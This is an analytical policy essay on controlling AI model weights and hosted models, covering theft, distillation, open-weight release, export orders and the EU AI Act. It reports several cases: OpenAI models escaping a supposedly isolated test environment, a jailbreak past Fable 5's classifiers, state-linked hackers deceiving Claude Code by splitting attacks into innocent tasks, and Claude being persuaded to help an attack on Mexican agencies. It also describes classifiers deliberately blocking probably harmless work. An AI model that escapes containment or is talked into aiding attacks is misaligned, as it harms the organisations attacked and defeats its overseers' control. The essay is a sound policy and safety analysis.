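At first, the company that trained a model controls every copy of its weights. Once the company or a thief publishes them, they are no longer scarce, because anyone can have a copy. The same weights can therefore start out as closely guarded as plutonium and end up as freely available as PGP, the 1990s encryption program.

### A trillion-parameter model

Developers measure a model's size by its parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. After training, developers can round the numbers to 8 or 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. The size of the file also determines how many chips it takes to hold the model, since each chip has limited memory (80 gigabytes for an H100).

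| Bits per parameter | File size | Time to send at one gigabit a second | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 25 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| 4 | 0.5 terabytes | 1.1 hours | 7 |

A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, so a practical minimum for the trillion-parameter model at 4 bits is one server with eight H100s. A data centre may provide up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without an American licence. Training a model the size of GPT-4 on 757 H100s would take years, but they could run 94 copies of the trillion-parameter model at once.

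A user who can tolerate slow output may not need AI chips. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them to produce each token (a word or part of a word). At 4 bits per parameter, the computer has to read 16 gigabytes from memory for each token. A server whose ordinary memory delivers 400 gigabytes a second could therefore produce up to 25 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

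Once weights have spread, a limited supply of chips restricts how many copies someone can run but doesn't stop them from running one. That restriction still matters for a company with millions of customers, or for hackers who want to probe thousands of networks at once. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that publishing weights shifts computing costs to the countries that use them, which suits a Chinese government short of chips. An essay in Lawfare calls open weights useless without the infrastructure around them. That may be true for a national health service, but one person looking for help with a crime needs very little infrastructure.

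### Security against theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It also gave developers a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A hobbyist | $1,000 |
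| 2 | One professional working for weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group of about ten, or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's hackers | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | $1 billion |

RAND thought that level 5 was not yet possible and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. It recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and limiting how fast data can leave the servers. The last measure works because the weights take up so much storage. If a company limited unexplained outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than 18 days to send two terabytes, although rounding the weights to 4 bits first would cut this to under five days.

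In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections for the weights of a new model, including more than 100 security controls, limits on outgoing data, and a requirement that two people approve access. The company aimed to stop most criminals and other attackers without state backing, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. It is hard to tell how much further the leading developers have gone since then, because publishing a detailed account of their defences would help thieves.

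Attackers have improved. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government test from March 2026 in which the best public AI models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt. None completed the whole attack. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards, got out of a test environment that the company had believed was isolated. They reached the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. This was a failure to contain AI models rather than a theft of weights, but OpenAI also has to keep its weights from getting out. RAND set its budgets before AI could do this much of a hacker's work, so an attacker with $10,000 may now be more dangerous than RAND assumed for level 2.

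The best-known leaks did not require hacking. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. In January 2024 a version of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Both cases suggest that a developer loses much of its control once it shares the weights, even with selected outsiders.

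### Distillation

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In 2023 a Stanford team trained a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, spending less than $500 on the examples and less than $100 on the training. In the team's own comparison, the copy did about as well as the original on simple instructions. Later that year, researchers at Berkeley found that such copies mostly learned the original's style and little of its knowledge.

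Distillation has since been attempted on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These figures are Anthropic's own, and it competes with all three companies. They average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a legitimate customer might also reach, so counting requests isn't enough to identify accounts used for distillation.

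These numbers don't support the idea that Chinese developers simply copied American models. Even if each of Moonshot's exchanges contained 10,000 word-pieces, the total would be 34 billion. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion, about 450 times as many. The copied answers could still have helped in the later stages of training, where developers use fewer but better examples. But distillation requires a capable model to start from and the chips to train it, so it weakens the control that chips provide without removing it.

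### Open models and their lag

Developers openly release far more model weights than anyone is known to have stolen. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged closed ones in general ability by about three months on average.

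The gap depends heavily on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, took first place on a popular leaderboard for building web pages within a day, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). It did much worse at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
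|---|---|---|
| Flaws in a browser component that the model exploited to run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. Ordinary customers can't do this, but anyone who runs Kimi K3 can switch off its safeguards. For a criminal choosing between a guarded closed model and an open one, the practical gap is therefore smaller than in the table.

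Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report a much longer lag of about two years between China and the United States, which leading Chinese AI founders attribute to a shortage of computing power. The founders want more chips, so they have a reason to emphasise the shortage, and their figure describes the country's position rather than a test of any open-weight model. The shorter estimates are more relevant to misuse. By those estimates, if a closed model gains a dangerous ability and its provider restricts access, defenders may have about half a year before an open-weight model can do the same.

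### Safeguards in published weights

Some safeguards disappear when a developer publishes the weights. A provider can run a safety classifier to check the requests its model receives and the answers it gives, but someone who downloads the model can leave the classifier out. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that users can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, or sometimes get around it with a carefully worded request. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

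Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out texts on biological threats before training several small models. The models kept their general abilities and still lacked the filtered knowledge after 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But they could still use the information if a user included it in the prompt, so filtering offers less protection when a model can search the web or a library.

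Filtering also works poorly against hacking. Most users never need detailed knowledge of dangerous biological viruses, so a developer can remove it with little loss to them. But a model that can find and repair a flaw in a program already has most of what is needed to exploit it. No limit like those on speed and altitude in GPS receivers could separate a defender's question about a piece of software from an attacker's.

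### Weights and 1990s cipher code

Published weights spread as cipher code did in the 1990s, but the two differ in ways that matter before publication.

| | Cipher source code | Weights of a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of creation** | A skilled programmer's time | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| **Can people read it?** | Programmers can | No |
| **Cost of running it** | Almost nothing, on any computer | At least one large server for the biggest models |
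| **Independent reinvention** | Easy from a published description | Requires many chips, a lot of data and a specialist team |
| **Status in American law** | Two appeals courts treated it as speech, one in a ruling later withdrawn | Unsettled |

A government has a realistic chance of finding the developer of a dangerous model in time to stop it from spreading, because only a few dozen organisations can train a model near the frontier, and all of them need a great many chips. The government could never have kept strong ciphers rare, because a graduate student could write one. Once a model's weights are published, the only remaining barrier to using it is the cost of a server.

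Weights are also much harder to inspect than a cipher's source code. An expert can read the code and see how long the cipher's keys are, but nobody can tell from a trillion numbers whether a model can give instructions for making a pathogen. Officials would have to test the model, and a test can miss an ability that somebody later brings out with better questions or more training.

A publisher also could not export model weights as a printed book, as was done with PGP. Even with one printed character for each 4-bit weight and 3,000 characters to a page, a trillion-parameter model would fill more than 300 million pages.

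### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a law against publishing weights would have to survive the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Supporters of open models cite *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which judges ruled that encryption source code is speech. They argue that weights are a kind of code, so banning their publication is censorship. In its *Public Interest Comment* (2024), the Abundance Institute told the US government that the amendment limits its power to restrict the publication or use of open models. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants a better argument than "code is speech". He thinks it should matter a lot that the technology is a large *language* model.

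The main reply is that people write source code partly for other people to read. An essay in Lawfare notes that the *Bernstein* court was considering a human-readable programming language. Nobody learns an idea by reading weights, which only do something when a computer runs them. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) examines whether weights are expressive or merely functional.

The fact that people can't read model weights doesn't by itself settle whether the First Amendment protects them. It protects music, and a digital recording of a song is also a long list of numbers. The difference may be that the recording always plays something a musician chose, whereas a model's developer doesn't know most of the answers it will give. But developers choose much of a model's character, and researchers publish weights so that others can study how a model works. A court could find that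 some releases are expressive and others are closer to shipping a machine.

Even if weights are speech, the government may still be able to restrict them. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting it online. The judges reasoned that the order was aimed at what the program did rather than what it expressed, so they applied a less demanding test. The same reasoning could support a law against publishing models that can help make biological weapons, but not one against models that give political answers the government dislikes.

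Lawyers disagree about how far this goes. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, a Lawfare article, discusses SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest models. Its writers disagree about the bill's merits but agree that the free-speech case against it is "quite weak". Another Lawfare essay warns that legislators risk losing in court if they aren't precise about which part of an AI system they are regulating.

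An AI company in Beijing has no First Amendment rights of its own, but Americans have some right to receive foreign publications. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who wants to download the Chinese model Kimi K3 might cite that case.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. Such protections usually mean clear standards, quick decisions and prompt review by a court. The appeals judges in *Bernstein* objected that the encryption rules lacked them. Vagle's recommendation seems sensible, since a government that includes these protections would lose little if weights turn out not to be speech. But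 it would have to tell developers what counts as dangerous, which officials can't yet measure well.

### The export listing of 2025

The United States first put model weights on its export-control list in January 2025, as part of the Diffusion Rule. The entry covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as GPT-4. It exempted published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send a model to a data centre in India but not to publish its weights for anyone to download. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, presents this exemption as the central contradiction of the policy.

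The exemption for published weights had a legal basis, because American export law generally doesn't cover published information. It also avoided an unenforceable rule about files that anyone could download. But it gave developers a reason to publish their weights, which makes them harder to control. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that the export controls also covered foreign models trained on American-controlled hardware, unless their developers published them.

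The listing had little practical effect because the government chose not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 rule deleted the entry for weights.

### Proposals to restrict open release

The release of Kimi K3 revived the argument in Washington over open models. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Many technology companies signed a letter in support of open models. Some accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated one, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful model and use it for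 military superiority or repression. Banning American companies from using Chinese weights wouldn't prevent that, since such a government could keep its best model secret.

An article in Just Security argues for testing and restricting Chinese models, partly because they helped with frauds that comparable American models nearly always refused to assist. It concedes that an American company can run an open model on its own hardware without sending any data to China. Another Just Security article argues that if the United States shut down its own open models, the rest of the world would build on Chinese ones. Hedlin similarly wants the government to make safer American open models a national priority. Such models would give businesses a better choice, but criminals would still choose the least safe model available.

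*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks whether a ban on open models could be implemented. A government could order websites to remove the files, forbid cloud companies to host them, and fine businesses that use them. Like the encryption controls, these measures would affect most of the public but wouldn't reach someone who already has the file on a drive. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. By the arithmetic above, the most promising chokepoints are the training run, the decision to publish, and the large data centres that run many copies.

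China may be better placed to act at the second of these, since most of the leading open models come from its companies. Cheung and Wang describe a tiered approach taking shape in Beijing. Developers would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside the country. This approach depends on officials putting each model in the right tier. CNAS warns that without reliable measurements some of these judgments may be wrong, and that a model released by mistake would spread worldwide.

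On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence. Other models containing restricted technology could be exported with a licence. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps, exempt technology that is already public, and simplify licences for open-source exports.

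Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, sees the draft as a potential shift away from Beijing's long support for open models. The exemptions make the shift a cautious one. Kimi K3 would stay available, and the draft's effect would depend largely on how often officials refused a licence for its successors. The consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the ministry published the draft.

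## Hosted AI models and the June 2026 export order

China's draft export controls would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models over the internet. Four months before China published the draft, the US government restricted this kind of use for two Anthropic models. Both went offline worldwide within hours, an effect that no government order could have had on a cipher.

A cipher runs on the user's own computer, so people can encrypt messages without involving anyone else. Every request to a hosted model goes through its provider, which can log it, refuse it, suspend the account or ask for identification first. The provider can also read the request, because the model processes it unencrypted. This resembles the Cold War arrangement in which guards checked what a foreign supercomputer had been running, except that software can check millions of requests a day. However, many requests arrive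 through other companies' products, so the provider may not know who typed them.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic had told the government about the launch of Fable 5 several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

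Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the treasury secretary about it. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five more companies called senior officials. On Friday morning the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

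The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person was, and it made no exception for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for every customer, including Americans, and kept its other models online.

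On 26 June a second letter allowed access to Mythos 5 again for the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

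Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. On the same day, the director of the CIA compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with restoring public access to one of them.

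### Two accounts of the danger

In his first letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, claimed more specifically that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) adds that no other department had reviewed it, and that Kessler said the law did not require such a review.

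Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much more ordinary technique, which consists essentially of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company later tested weaker models on the examples in Amazon's report. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw, and every other model the company tested could do this too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

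These tests are the company's own, and it had an obvious reason to play down the danger. But Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs a security company, came to a similar view after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic gave her before the order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defence.

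Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, and both can use code that demonstrates an exploit. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) notes that security teams often use such code to understand and fix a flaw. Both groups can ask for the code in identical words, so the text of a request doesn't show whether a defender or an attacker sent it.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the ability that worried him (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). If Anthropic's tests are right, other models did have it, and the order stopped law-abiding customers from using a tool that attackers could still get elsewhere. Anthropic's account of this technique is therefore the more convincing one. It doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe, because someone might have found a worse bypass.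 Anthropic itself expects people to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of a model's forbidden abilities.

### A switch that could not sort users

The US government spent most of the 1990s failing to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but it cut off their access to Fable 5 in one evening. To comply, Anthropic had to cut off everyone else too, because an AI company usually knows only a customer's email address and perhaps a payment card, neither of which proves citizenship.

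Nationality is also a poor guide to purpose. The order cut off a Canadian hospital's security staff along with Russian military intelligence. If Anthropic had been able to sort its customers by nationality, an American criminal would have kept access. Providers could collect identity documents from every customer in advance, as banks do. They could then enforce a nationality rule and make it harder for a suspended user to return under another name, but they still wouldn't know what the next request was for.

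A hosted model is a chokepoint for an ability only until a published model can do the same thing. Anthropic controlled all access to Fable 5, but anyone who only wanted to find the flaws in Amazon's report could download Kimi K2.7. The British estimate of July 2026 is that published models catch up in hacking after about four to seven months.

### Whether access is an export

Export law traditionally applies when something crosses a border, but Fable 5's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. Under the American "deemed export" rule, however, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. BIS can also tell a single company in a private letter that it needs a licence. Such letters usually concern sales of chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations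 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter: a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries. The second is an odd basis for the rule, which also covered civilians such as a Canadian paralegal.

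The legal analysis depends on what the government was trying to control. Rozenshtein thinks model weights fit export law best, but ordinary users never receive them. The model's answers might also qualify, because the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled. Access to a running model is the most doubtful candidate, because BIS's long-standing opinions exempt software used over a network and rented computing power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Baker McKenzie describes as authorising controls on remote access to American technology. The House vote suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

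Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's position weak. Lutnick named the two models in his letter but didn't mention particular answers, so the theory about answers doesn't fit the letter. BIS also wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. The government could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's abilities by distillation, which would make access almost as good as possession. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it.

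That comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States, where the exemption applies. It helps less with users abroad, since sending them object code can be an export, although Anthropic sent its foreign users only answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew it a week later. In July, S&P Global reports, Kessler warned that BIS could still restrict the models of developers who don't cooperate with the government before release, so the threat remains even though the legal basis is uncertain. BIS was more careful with its November rule on rented chips, which Morrison Foerster describes as a control on how data centres use the chips. Before publishing their draft, Chinese officials also discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to restrict foreigners'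 use of the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne.

### How a safety classifier draws the line

Anthropic relies heavily on safety classifiers, which are AI systems smaller than the model they protect. The classifiers can't detect a user's intentions, so they sort requests by the kind of task.

| Kind of request | Example | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Build a chain of exploits | Block |
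| Ambiguous | Search a program for security flaws | Block |
| Probably harmless | Some routine debugging | Block, as a safety margin |
| Clearly harmless | Most ordinary programming | Allow |

The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block on purpose. Classifiers make mistakes, and one that blocks these requests too is less likely to miss something dangerous. The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak, because someone who gets just past the classifier will usually reach only a task in the margin. Anthropic says this is roughly what Amazon's researchers did. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

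During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Moussouris was wrong that nothing could be done about the behaviour, but right about the drawback. The benefit seems small because when the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests could find the same flaws.

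False alarms are hard to avoid because attackers are rare. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of harmful requests that a classifier blocks, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the chance that a blocked request is really harmful is

p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·f]

The figures below are invented, but they illustrate the effect of a wider margin. Suppose a provider receives 10 million programming requests a day and one in 10,000 is part of an attack. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones.

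| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked (t) | 99% | 99.9% |
| Harmless requests blocked (f) | 1% | 3% |
| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 99,990 | 299,970 |
| Chance that a blocked request is harmful | 0.98% | 0.33% |

Even with the narrow margin, about 99 out of 100 blocked requests are harmless. The wide margin stops nine more harmful requests but blocks another 199,980 harmless ones, or about 22,000 for each additional harmful request stopped. Blocking that many would be absurd to prevent a spam email, but it might be justified to keep a hospital's network running.

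Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a classifier that catches one version of a request will probably catch similar ones. But the provider still needs to notice accounts that fail repeatedly.

### Less restricted models for vetted users

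Providers can reduce false alarms by finding out who the user is. Nearly all requests from a bank's security team to find flaws in the bank's software are honest, so the provider can safely answer many that it would refuse from a stranger. This is the reasoning behind Mythos 5. American lorry drivers similarly need an extra security check only if they want to carry explosives or other dangerous loads.

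Vetting was already becoming official policy. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

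Vetting a hosted model's users is safer than giving the weights to approved researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA, because a vetted user never receives the weights and the provider can cut off their access the same day. However, someone has to choose the users. Large companies and federal agencies are easy to check, but a volunteer who maintains free software that much of the internet depends on may never be approved. If a minister can change the list of users at any time, the government also gains power over companies that rely on the model.

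### The missing context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that no amount of work on a model can stop people from misusing it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and ask the reader to open the attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for an accurate news summary and add the misleading part later.

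Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters that block harmful links. They make an exception for a few kinds of content that are harmful whatever the user does with them, such as sexual images of children. A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between them. Since Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, the disagreement is mostly about how often safeguards belong in each place.

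The June dispute supports them on hacking, since a request to fix a program's flaws doesn't reveal whether the user is an attacker. Their argument is weaker for biological weapons. They wrote that the relevant information was already on the internet and that the laboratory work was the hard part, but by 2025 several developers could no longer rule out that their models would help novices with such weapons. Models also have more context than they did in 2024. A model that works for hours on someone's computer may have information about which network it is breaking into, which a chatbot asked to write one email would lack, though the user can still lie about having permission.

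#### What providers catch

The provider has information that the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that finding malicious accounts afterwards is much easier than building safety into a model. The provider's analysts can look at hundreds of requests together and may be able to connect them to an attack that has already happened. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor found little public evidence of how well this worked. There is more now, mostly from the providers.

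In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations. They had told the model that they worked for a security company testing its clients' defences, and split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. The deception worked much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Anthropic noticed the pattern, closed the accounts over the next ten days and warned the targets, but the hackers had already broken into a few of the organisations.

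In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked for help with a status report that suggested the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. Monitoring exposed the operation.

Other misuse goes on for longer. Also in February 2026, the Israeli security firm Gambit reported that a hacker had used Claude for about a month to attack Mexican government agencies and steal around 150 gigabytes of data. Claude objected at first but then complied. Anthropic banned the accounts after investigating. Nobody knows how many similar cases providers have missed, so the published successes can't show what share of misuse providers catch.

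Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. A law firm or hospital may reasonably prefer an open-weight model because nobody else can monitor its use, but criminals would prefer one for the same reason.

### Refusals and the separation of safety from use

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are in one way a clear example of separation. The public and security teams use the same model under different restrictions, and Anthropic changed the public's restrictions in under three weeks by training a new classifier. This is more like a shop refusing to sell spray paint to a child than a law requiring changes to the can. But Anthropic also trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests, so some of the restrictions are built into the product.

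The work is much harder to divide between institutions because a classifier's safety margin affects both how well the product works and who may use it for what. The engineers who build the classifier have to decide which security work counts as dangerous, and their mistakes determine which customers get an answer. A brake engineer makes no such decision about who may drive. Doing what an honest operator intends is also part of technical safety, and a wider margin makes the model worse at it.

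Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees responsibility moving from governments to companies, which have to monitor users and judge their intentions. In Kraakman's terms, the companies are now chaperones, but they also compete for those users' money. A company may block too little because refusals annoy customers, or too much because it fears another federal order.

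Officials could leave the engineering to companies if they could say what a classifier has to achieve. In June they had no standard for this, but Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if weaker models can do the same. A shared scale would make the next dispute easier to settle, although the government would be using it to judge the companies that wrote it.

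## The EU AI Act and the choice between regulating models and uses

In June 2026 American officials tried to govern a general-purpose model with export law. The European Union already had a statute written partly for such models. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes one set of duties on companies that develop general-purpose models and another on companies that sell or use AI for listed purposes, such as hiring.

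### A draft organised by purpose

The European Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI systems by their "intended purpose", the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Software for sorting job applications counted as high-risk, so its provider would have to test and document it before selling it. The provider of a spam filter would have almost no duties.

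European product law already classified products by the purpose their provider stated. A thermometer sold for detecting fevers is a medical device, while one sold for cooking isn't. This test is convenient because officials can read the provider's documents instead of guessing what customers will do.

A model that can write letters, software and exam questions has no single purpose for its provider to describe. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the talks among member states, proposed exempting general-purpose systems from the Act until a company gave them a regulated purpose. That company would then take on the provider's duties, although it might know little about how the system worked. A year later the member states wanted some of the duties for high-risk systems to apply to any general-purpose system that customers might use in a high-risk way, unless its provider had ruled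 out such uses. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for separate duties on the developers of the underlying models.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself. They wanted codes of conduct for model developers. In December the negotiators agreed on binding rules for all general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable.

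### Duties for models and duties for uses

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data, as the European Commission explains in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. A voluntary code describes how to comply. Most leading Western developers signed it, but Meta did not, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026).

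The Act presumes that a model falls under the stricter rules if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about half as many as GPT-4's training took. The Commission can change this threshold or apply the stricter rules to a model below it (*Article 51*, published by the European Commission). A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will (*Art. 52 AI Act*, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman).

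A common approximation shows which models the threshold catches:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, uses 32 billion of them per token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training took 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a third of the compute that triggers the Act's presumption of systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate Kimi K2 individually, even though it was one of the strongest open-weight models of 2025.

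The Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on the intended use, regardless of the model's size. The Act lists fields such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and a system intended for a listed use in one of them is usually high-risk, whether it contains GPT-4 or a few hundred lines of statistical code.

### From the developer to the employer

Suppose a developer trains a model above the threshold. A software company builds it into a product that ranks job applicants, and a retailer uses the product to hire shop staff.

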